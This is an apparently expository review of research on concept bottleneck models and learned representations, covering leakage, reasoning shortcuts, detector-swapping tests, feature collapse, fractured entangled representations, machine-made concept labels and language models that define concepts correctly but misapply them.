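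Remedies without extra labels did worse. On the version with every pair, adding reconstruction, an entropy bonus, or both improved neither the concepts nor the rule. Contrastive learning, which trains the extractor to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, reduced collapse. But a classifier that uses all ten values can still assign them to the wrong digits.

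### Leakage through concept activations

Joint shortcuts concern which value the extractor outputs for a concept. A bottleneck model can also misuse the probability it assigns to that value, because many such models pass probabilities to the inference layer instead of yes-or-no values.

Suppose two bird species both have black wings and no other concept in the model distinguishes them. The extractor outputs 0.9 for "black wings" on every image of the first species and 0.7 on every image of the second. Both numbers are above 0.5, so the concept is predicted correctly for every bird. But an inference layer with a threshold of 0.8 can tell the species apart perfectly. This is called leakage, because the layer is using a difference that has nothing to do with wings.

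Joint training minimizes the label loss plus the concept loss times a weight λ, which can reward this leak. If the extractor output 0.9 for both species, its average concept loss would be −ln 0.9, or 0.11. Lowering the second species to 0.7 raises the average to 0.23, but the label loss can then fall to almost zero from ln 2, or 0.69, the loss from guessing between two equally common species. The leak therefore lowers the total loss for any λ below about 5.5.

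*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the usual definitions of leakage in terms of mutual information, which is how much one can learn about one variable by observing another. Task leakage occurs when a concept's activation contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept contains 0 bits about the species, since both species have black wings, and the activation contains 1 bit. Leakage between concepts occurs when one concept's activation contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does. Activations are continuous and often have many dimensions, so in practice researchers can only estimate these quantities.

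Leakage also makes this kind of model's reported confidence misleading. An output of 0.7 should mean some doubt about the wings, but here it encodes the second species. All the predictions are right and the average confidence is 0.8, so the concept ECE is 0.2. Someone who chose the most uncertain images to annotate would always pick the second species and learn nothing, because those predictions are already right.

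In the extreme case, the concepts become irrelevant. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that several recent models use one matrix to compute concept activations from image features and another to compute labels from those activations. Applying two matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single matrix, so such a model can act as an ordinary linear classifier whatever its concepts are. On a dataset with 100 classes of photographs, these models were right more than 85% of the time even when their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear step before the concept layer so that the two matrices can't be combined into one.

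### Swapping detectors between models

If a detector and its inference layer have adapted to each other's errors, the detector should fail when paired with another model's inference layer. In June 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez turned this idea into a test. They train several models independently on the same task with the same list of concepts, then join one model's detector to another's inference layer, or head. If accuracy holds up, the two models use their concepts in the same way. Scoring the swapped models requires only ordinary task labels, but the models' concepts must be in the same order, which in practice means that training used at least some concept labels.

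Their first task uses generated images of a single circle, square or triangle in one of three colours, small or large, on the left or the right. These properties give ten yes-or-no concepts, and the label is one of five classes based on shape and colour. They trained five models at each of three values of λ, which gives five original pairs and 20 swapped pairs for each value.

| Weight of concept labels (λ) | Original pairs | Swapped pairs | Agreement with true concepts | Heads given the true concepts |
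|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

At the lowest weight, the models classify almost every image correctly, but their swapped accuracy is about what guessing among five classes would give. Their agreement with the true concept values is only 51.6%. Each image has one shape, one colour, one size and one side, so if these are equally common, a detector that always reports "absent" would do better, agreeing with 60% of the true values.

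The true concepts determine the class completely in this task, so the models didn't need any extra information, but little in their training favored the intended code. Swapped accuracy also varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points at λ = 0.01. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to each model learning its own permutation of the concepts, so that a few pairs match by luck.

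Their remedy is to train one detector with five heads at once. Identical heads would converge on the same solution, so each head loses a random 20% of the concept activations at every step. A private code then helps only if all five heads can use it. At λ = 0.1, the five heads raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%, and adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised it to 50.5%. At λ = 0.01, the gains were smaller, reaching 27.1% and 29.5%. Raising the weight of the concept labels to 1 solved the problem completely, so the remedy is mainly useful when those labels are too scarce or noisy to weight heavily.

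The second task used the bird dataset, with 200 species, 112 concepts and λ = 1. Swapping lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.7% to 70.2%, and the detectors matched 95.7% of the concept labels. They did clearly better than chance even on the hardest concepts.

This is good evidence that the models share a code, but weaker evidence that the code has its intended meaning. All the detectors learned from the same labels and started from the same pretrained network, so they can all make the same mistake. One such mistake is likely with the bird labels, because the standard preparation of the dataset gives every image of a species the same concept labels. A detector can therefore do well on "grey legs" by recognizing the species, even in a photograph where branches hide the legs.

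The test can also raise false alarms. If two models learn good concepts without concept labels but output them in different orders, swapping will fail. Low swapped accuracy shows that the two models' outputs have different meanings. Someone still has to look at annotated images to find out whether renaming the outputs would be enough.

### Five detectors and a bird's grey legs

The same study used the five bird detectors as an ordinary ensemble to find which concepts are uncertain in a single photograph. One test image shows a groove-billed ani, a black bird that the model mistook for a shiny cowbird. The detectors' predictions agreed on its black wings but differed on its legs and bill.

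| Concept | Outputs of the five detectors | Average | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Grey legs | 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03, 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| All-purpose bill | 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03, 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

For the legs, an average of 0.52 has a total entropy of 1.00 bit. The five separate entropies are 0.14, 0.98, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.08, with an average of 0.32. The remaining 0.68 bits are disagreement. (The paper gives 0.47 because it uses natural logarithms, for which the maximum is 0.69 instead of 1.)

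To test how much the legs affect the answer, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez set "grey legs" to 0.52 for all five detectors and recomputed the uncertainty about the species. That uncertainty fell by 0.18 in the paper's units, one of the largest effects of any single concept. They attribute the wrong answer to the legs, but the detectors are almost as uncertain about the bill. The first and fourth give low values for both concepts, and the third and fifth give high values for both, which suggests that the detectors disagree more about the kind of bird than about its legs.

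Across all the test images, uncertainty about the species tended to be higher when the model was wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.46 between uncertainty and correctness, so it is a moderately useful warning about wrong answers. The study gives no figure for whether the disputed concepts were also the wrong ones.

The larger gap is that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report ensemble uncertainty only for the birds, where the concepts were mostly sound. The models trained with λ = 0.01 would have been a better test, because they were almost always right about the label but no better than chance on the concepts. If each of them learned its own code, the detectors should disagree about nearly everything, which would be a clear warning. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published the measurement. The ensemble would also miss any error that all five detectors share.

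### Probabilistic bottleneck models

A probabilistic concept bottleneck model is designed to represent uncertainty about concepts with one network. For each concept, it outputs a normal distribution over points in a small space instead of a single number. The model draws many points from this distribution and compares each with two learned reference points, one for "present" and one for "absent". Averaging these comparisons gives the concept's probability, and a wide distribution indicates uncertainty.

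Its record on calibration is mixed. In the 2024 tests of BEARS, its concept ECE was slightly lower than plain DeepProbLog's on MNIST-Half and more clearly lower on BDD-OIA (0.68 against 0.84). But the BDD-OIA figures predate the bug fixes by van Krieken and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of that advantage is real. The design also has no obvious way to detect a shortcut. The width of the distribution can reflect a blurred image, but the labels don't train this network to be uncertain about a wrong meaning any more than they train other single networks to be.

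Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a further weakness using images they generated of cartoon robots. Models sorted the robots into two types by features such as head shape, antennae and feet. Because the researchers wrote the true rule themselves, they could estimate leakage directly by measuring how much more information each predicted concept contained about the label and the other concepts than its true value did.

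| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The probabilistic model leaked most on both measures, but the figures come from a single training run, and on the first measure it leaked only slightly more than the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a number. The benchmark also left some concepts out on purpose. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the models had only six specific foot shapes as concepts, and 40% of the test robots had one of four others. No combination of the listed concepts can describe those feet, so any model that passes on extra information about the image will register as leaking. How much the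 probabilistic model leaks with a complete list is unknown.

The lowest score in the table is also misleading. The energy-based model's concepts leak nothing because, until someone corrects a concept, the model predicts the label directly from the image without using them.

Skirzyński and colleagues also describe a check that needs no estimate of information. They replaced a model's concept outputs with its own yes-or-no answers, for example 0.7 with "present". This changes no answer about any concept, so a head that uses only those answers should be unaffected. One of the models they tested was a label-free bottleneck, which learns its concepts from CLIP's scores instead of human labels. Its accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points. A drop could also mean that the head was making good use of the model's uncertainty about the concepts, which rounding removes. But accuracy also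 fell, by 14.7 points, when they supplied the true concept values, and the loss of useful uncertainty can't explain that.

### Whether leakage is always harmful

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't reliably recognize reptiles, and people will prefer a black box that can.

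The proposal is to permit what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, which has two conditions. The model's internal representation must contain the information about the label that the listed concepts lack, and it must keep the information about each listed concept in a separate part, so that a person can correct that concept without changing the rest. To encourage both, training adds a second label loss, computed after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values.

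Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 additional unnamed activations, and the other had none and little opportunity to leak. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly and the other 47.6%. Their concept detectors ranked images with a concept above images without it about equally well (93.7% and 93.9%). For each species, the five activations with the largest weights in the leaky model included on average 4.3 of the five most important concepts in the other model. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

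Critics object that correcting a leaky concept can have unpredictable effects, because the correction may also overwrite the hidden information. The bird experiment is good evidence against this objection, at least for models trained this way. Critics also argue that a user who sees only the named concepts can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is better than none, and that even a model without leakage explains only part of the task when concepts are missing. But the leaky model's extra 26 points of accuracy come from activations that nobody can read. A user could check all 22 concepts, find them correct and certain, and still not know why the model chose one species over another.

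A third worry is that leaked information may stop working under new conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. It happens in the robot benchmark. The concept embedding model encoded whether unfamiliar feet were pointy, but not in a form that a classifier trained on robots with familiar feet could reliably use. That classifier recovered the information only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, while a simple classifier trained on the unfamiliar robots recovered it at least 99% of the time.

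People who rely on concept confidence most need to know where the extra information goes. The 0.7 for "black wings" can still be a valid estimate if that information passes through separate, unnamed activations, but it no longer measures doubt if the model uses the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 to carry the information. Good rankings don't show which has happened, because they depend only on the order of the outputs.

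### Latent classes and two tests for leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, describes a design that represents dependence between concepts while trying to keep leakage out. The model assumes that each image belongs to one of K hidden classes, each with a typical profile of concepts. Within a class the concepts are independent, and the model mixes the classes:

p(concept vector | image) = Σ p(class k | image) × Π p(concept j | class k, image)

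where the sum runs over classes and the product over concepts. Even two classes are enough for the split that separate outputs can't represent. One class can stand for "pedestrian, no red light" and the other for "red light, no pedestrian", each with a weight of 0.5.

Correcting one concept then updates the others. Suppose the first class gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "red light" 0.1, and the second class does the reverse. If the classes start with equal weights of 0.5, each concept also has a probability of 0.5. When a person confirms a pedestrian, the weight of the first class rises to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, and the probability of a red light falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

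On the birds, the model learned such classes without being told the species. One class groups uniformly black birds from several families, including the groove-billed ani and the shiny cowbird, the two species in the dispute over grey legs. The model's concept ECE on this dataset was 0.011, compared with 0.024 for an ordinary bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 0.010 and 0.050. These are good results, but the model learned from concept labels, so they don't show that it would recognize concepts that the task labels leave ambiguous.

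The head receives only zeros and ones. For each image, the model draws concept vectors from its distribution and averages the resulting predictions. If the outputs for the two black-winged species are 0.9 and 0.7, "black wings" is 1 in 90% of the draws for one and 70% for the other, so the average probability of the first species can differ by at most 0.2 between their images. A head that receives 0.9 and 0.7 directly can separate the species completely. Small differences across a hundred concepts could still add up, so the design needs testing.

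The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and trains the model again. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, the latent class model's accuracy was 1.0%. A label-free bottleneck, which passes on continuous activations, reached 65.3%, about the same as with the real concept labels. This agrees with what Tapli and colleagues found with random strings.

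The second test replaces all of a model's concept predictions with the listed true values. Accuracy rose for the latent class model and fell sharply for the label-free model, whose head had relied on something other than the concepts.

The shuffling test is demanding, because training strongly rewards leakage when the concepts are meaningless. But the result was obtained with weights of at least 0.1 on the concept loss, and the swapping experiments show how much can depend on that weight. The second test is easier to pass, since a model that leaks a little may still gain more from correct concepts than it loses. Both tests also assume that the concept labels are correct. For the CIFAR images, those labels come from CLIP, so a model could pass both tests while reproducing CLIP's mistakes.

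## Networks whose concepts have no names

Most neural networks, including ordinary image classifiers and language models, have no output called "pedestrian", but they can still contain something like concepts. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of internal activity that responds to some property of the input, and a feature can respond to pedestrians even if nobody has labelled it.

When a network's concepts have no names, swapping two of them is no longer an error. If one feature responds to pedestrians and another to red lights, it doesn't matter which is which. Merging them is still a problem, because a network with a single feature for both can't tell them apart. So is a feature whose meaning depends on the context, such as one that responds to pedestrians by day and to street lamps at night. But without a list of true concepts, researchers can't count remappings or compute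 a concept ECE, so they need other ways to decide which features are poor.

### Three working criteria

One test of a feature is whether it reappears when the network is retrained from a different random start. If it does, it probably isn't an accident of one run. But this test misses faults that every run shares, just as agreement between networks doesn't prove that their concepts are right.

The training method alone can lead separately trained networks to learn the same features. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies small networks that learn to output their input unchanged. Every layer could simply pass its input on, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, tended to produce other structures, and the same ones from different starting points. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) concerns two networks, possibly of different sizes, that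 learn from different views of the same data. It treats SGD as adding a hidden penalty on large gradients, which selects one kind of solution from many that fit equally well. In both cases, a feature that reappears after retraining may reflect a bias of SGD more than the data.

A second criterion is transfer. Engineers keep the trained layers fixed, add a small new output layer and train only that layer on another task. If it learns the task from a few examples, the features presumably capture something general. But the result depends on the choice of task. A single feature that responds to both pedestrians and red lights works in a system that warns drivers to brake, but it fails in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights but must still brake for pedestrians.

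The third criterion is consistent use. A model that can add pens and pencils should also be able to add chickens and ducks. This criterion misses concepts that are consistently wrong, such as a belief that every sonnet has 12 lines. It also can't distinguish one mechanism from two separate ones that always give the same result.

### Feature collapse

Write φ(x) for the internal representation of an input x, and h for the later layers, which compute the output h(φ(x)). If two inputs have the same representation, then

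φ(x₁) = φ(x₂) implies h(φ(x₁)) = h(φ(x₂)), whatever h is

In feature collapse, a network's early layers, φ, map two different inputs to the same features, so the later layers can't be sure about one input and unsure about the other. Recalibrating the later layers doesn't help, and neither does using an ensemble of later layers that share φ.

Training a network on labels doesn't require it to preserve differences that don't affect the label. A network trained only on "stop" and "go" can map pedestrians and red lights to the same point. If engineers later add an output for "pedestrian", it will give the same probability for every image at that point, so it can't separate the pedestrians from the red lights even if it is well calibrated.

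Unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous. If an image of a fallen tree lands on the point for a clear road, the network outputs "go" with the confidence it has on a clear road. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 in models that estimate uncertainty from an input's distance to the training examples, measured inside the network. They found that training can push unfamiliar inputs onto the points of familiar ones, which makes the distances meaningless. Their remedy was to keep internal distances roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

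a × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ b × ‖x₁ − x₂‖, with a and b above zero

The lower bound rules out collapse, but distance between images is a poor measure of difference in meaning. A pedestrian far away changes only a few pixels, while a little fog changes nearly all of them.

A network shouldn't preserve every difference between its inputs. To recognize a red light in any weather, for example, it has to ignore the weather. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that a network's activations start to occupy far fewer dimensions around the time it begins to generalize. This compression can therefore be a sign of good learning, and whether it does harm depends on which differences the network discards.

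Andolfi and Giunchiglia could see collapse directly in models with named digits, because the networks used only two or three of the ten values. To find collapse in a network whose concepts have no names, someone has to suspect that it confuses two particular kinds of input and then compare their internal representations.

### Underspecification

Two networks can also be equally accurate and certain while relying on different features. In city traffic, one "stop" classifier may recognize the shape of a person while another responds to zebra crossings. The second network's confidence does not indicate that training could just as well have produced the first.

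In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification. They trained image, language and medical models several times, changing little more than the random seed. The models scored about equally on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, such as corrupted images. Changing the training algorithm can have a similar effect, as in Gao and Jiang's experiments with bird and cat photographs.

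Comparing several networks reveals underspecification only on inputs that separate the features, such as a pedestrian far from any crossing. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a harder case, in which two representations are equivalent on all the observed data but respond differently to an intervention (a deliberate change to some part of the process). It gives fractured entangled representations as an example.

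### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which holds that ordinary training tends to produce networks with two faults, fracture and entanglement. Fracture means that a network represents one concept several times in disconnected pieces, like a program with five copies of the same function. Entanglement means that things that should be independent affect each other, so changing the hair colour in a generated portrait might also change the trees in the background.

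The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm varied them to produce the next generation. A small network drew each picture by converting each pixel's position into a colour. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with SGD to draw the same picture. The two skulls look identical. The only inputs are pixel positions, so each neuron's activity over all inputs is also a picture, and one can look at every step of the computation.

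In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows the skull's symmetry. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens the mouth and changing another makes the skull wink, while changing a weight in the SGD network distorts the picture in ways that have no clear meaning.

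No output-based measure of uncertainty could distinguish these networks, because they give practically the same colour for every pixel. An ensemble of the two would show no disagreement, and there are no other inputs to test. The difference appears only when the weights change, as they do when a network continues to learn.

Kumar and colleagues look for similar faults in language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese incorrectly in all three. In April 2025, GPT-4o correctly replaced every second number in a list in all three trials, but failed each time when asked to do the same with words in a sentence. These tests are small and the models are old. The addition results also don't show that a model has two adding mechanisms, since a single mechanism would also fail if it received the wrong numbers from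 the sentence about animals.

Studies of models' inner workings are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite one study which found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracks the board with many narrow rules. A typical rule applies only when a player has just placed a piece on one particular square and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

### Objections to the hypothesis

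A network's features may look disordered only because we examine them one neuron at a time. A combination of neurons could be symmetric even if no single neuron is. Kumar and colleagues tested this by finding the main directions of variation in each layer and changing many weights at once in random directions. The SGD network's skull still lost its structure, while the evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways.

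It's also unclear why we should expect a network trained on a single picture to learn that skulls are symmetric. With thousands of skulls, one shared mechanism might be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. GPT-4 no longer had GPT-3's trouble with animals, which fits this idea. Kumar and colleagues accept the possibility but reply that GPT-4 may have been trained on more examples of each kind. They add that data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is evidence that large models are fractured.

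Training usually led to fracture, but the outcome also depended on the architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues trained networks on the skull and two other Picbreeder images. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights, some symmetric features appeared. They also repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly. Results were best at a particular depth for each image and worsened quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

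The score is the share of weights that one can change slightly while an AI model still recognizes the object in the picture. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three images, and removing similar neurons scored at least 0.05. One weakness of the score is that it counts a weight that does nothing the same as one that opens the mouth in the picture.

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original hypothesis, offer evidence against a more basic objection, that internal order doesn't matter if the answers are right. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first. The first network then had to do its task while keeping its activations easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns.

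They tested this on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. In one ordinary run, a small language-model-style network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve examples it hadn't seen. With the added term, the median run over eight random starts needed about a twelfth as many steps to reach that point, not counting the work of training the second network. Modular arithmetic is perfectly regular, so a preference for regular activations may suit it better than it suits street scenes or ordinary text.

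### Symbols that lead to the right answer

Large pretrained models, or foundation models, can supply named concepts without a detector trained for each task. An engineer can prompt one to identify the objects in an image and pass its output to a program. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), Stein, Velingker and colleagues compared this approach with neuro-symbolic predictors trained on final answers, using five tasks. The best trained predictor was more accurate on three tasks, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and the best prompted model was more accurate on the other two.

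Stein and colleagues then examined questions that Scallop, one of the training systems, had answered correctly and a prompted Gemini model had got wrong. Scallop's symbols were correct in only 14% of these cases for images of simple objects, 16% for leaves and none for stories about family relationships. They call getting the right answer from wrong symbols "symbol hallucination". The term covers reasoning shortcuts, and also cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols lead to the right answer.

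In one family story, Gemini extracted the correct relationships, but the program couldn't derive an answer from them. Scallop wrongly identified Benjamin as Timothy's son, and the program then gave the right answer. For leaves, the program needs the edge, shape and texture, which are often hard to see. When people checked Scallop's outputs, 59% disagreed with it about the edge and 60% about the shape. On texture, their agreement with each other was barely above chance.

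The comparison includes only questions that Gemini got wrong, so the low percentages don't describe Scallop's performance in general. If Gemini reads a story correctly and the program still fails, Scallop can succeed only with different symbols. The prompted model isn't trained on the final answers, so it isn't under the pressure that creates shortcuts, but it can still misread an image. The study didn't measure the confidence of either approach.

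### Concept labels made by other models

Foundation models can also supply the concept labels for training a bottleneck model. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the ones that come with three datasets. On images of birds, Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, was right 97% of the time when it marked a concept as present, and it found 90% of the true cases. On computer-generated images of coloured shapes, those figures were 18% and 64%. One likely reason is that these images look unlike its training data.

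The table gives the scores of bottleneck models trained on each kind of label. The first number is the F1 score on the final label, and the second measures how well the model ranks images with a concept above images without it.

| Images | Dataset's own concept labels | Scores from CLIP | Labels from Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
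| Birds | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On all three datasets, the model trained on CLIP's scores predicted labels about as well as the model with the dataset's own concept labels, but its concepts were far worse. (On the usual scale for the second measure, guessing gives 0.5. It's unlikely that so many detectors rank images backwards, so the scale here is probably different, and only comparisons between the models are safe.)

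Machine-made labels can also make a model's confidence misleading. A detector can copy Grounding DINO's mistakes with high confidence and still look well calibrated when judged against Grounding DINO's labels. Debole and colleagues suggest taking the annotating model's confidence into account during training, but haven't tested this. Doing so would help only if that model is less confident where its labels are wrong. They also left larger annotating models for later work.

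### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Concepts in a language model do have names, because people ask about them in words. The model can therefore define "slant rhyme" correctly and still fail to recognize one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after the fake villages of Russian legend.

The argument resembles the one about which digits a set of sums can determine. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A few exam questions can be enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables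 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model that can misunderstand concepts in other ways can pass the same exam even when its interpretation is wrong (f ≠ f*).

Mancoridis and colleagues used a concept's definition as its keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could classify examples of the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

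In a further test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the same model whether the text was an example. The table gives the share of failures. For classification and self-contradiction, the paper doubles this share so that guessing scores 1, but the table shows it without doubling.

| Model | Wrong classification | Failed to write an example | Failed edit | Contradicted itself |
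|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Another procedure needed no human graders. After a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. Across nine models, the grades differed from the expected grades about 31% of the time. The paper calls this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may approve its own wrong answers. But some mismatches could come from ambiguous questions or calculation slips rather than from misunderstanding the concept.

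An online reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in humans. It also criticizes the lack of a human comparison and the doubled figures. The first two objections are strong. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the concern about difficulty only with examples of mistakes that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. When they required several correct classifications along with the definition, later answers were only slightly more reliable.

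The objection about doubling is fair for classification, but the reply also wrongly halves the figures for writing and editing, which the paper never doubled. The real failure rate there is about 40%, not 20%. Even according to the reply, with its lower figures, people would probably fail less often. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

A model's overall consistency was a poor guide to how well it used concepts. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it failed half of the edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself far more often than most of the other models but made the fewest mistakes in writing and editing. Contradictions could still help to identify which of a model's answers are wrong.

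### Does confidence fall where concept use is poor?

A language model can express doubt in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one way and badly in another. Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing its repeated answers to the same question, or by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

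*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) samples many of a model's answers to each question and groups those with the same meaning, which it calls a concept. It uses the share of samples in a group as the model's confidence in that answer. For base models, which have had no further training as assistants, this confidence matched accuracy well. Despite its title, the paper doesn't test whether models apply concepts correctly, and a model can be well calibrated about which answer is right but still be wrong about when a term applies.

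Stated confidence did much worse in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which asked six leading models to judge authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The task is unusual, however, and a model can fail at it without misunderstanding any concept.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares types of error. Stated confidence was highest for invented facts, at 0.84 before the model answered and 0.76 afterwards, and lowest for failures of reasoning. These results don't show how confident a model is when it misapplies a concept. Its confidence might drop if the mistake resembles a failure of reasoning, or stay as high as it does for an invented fact if the model has learned a firm but wrong version of the concept.

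None of these studies tests whether models show more uncertainty where they use concepts poorly, and good calibration on factual questions doesn't establish that they do. The experiments by Mancoridis and colleagues could test this with small changes. For each concept that a model defines correctly, researchers would record its word probabilities, stated confidence, disagreement between repeated answers and probe outputs on every example it has to classify. They would then check whether each measure indicates more uncertainty on the examples the model misclassifies. The examples compared would need to be similarly difficult, because a measure that only reflects difficulty would also indicate uncertainty on hard uses of concepts that the model understands well.
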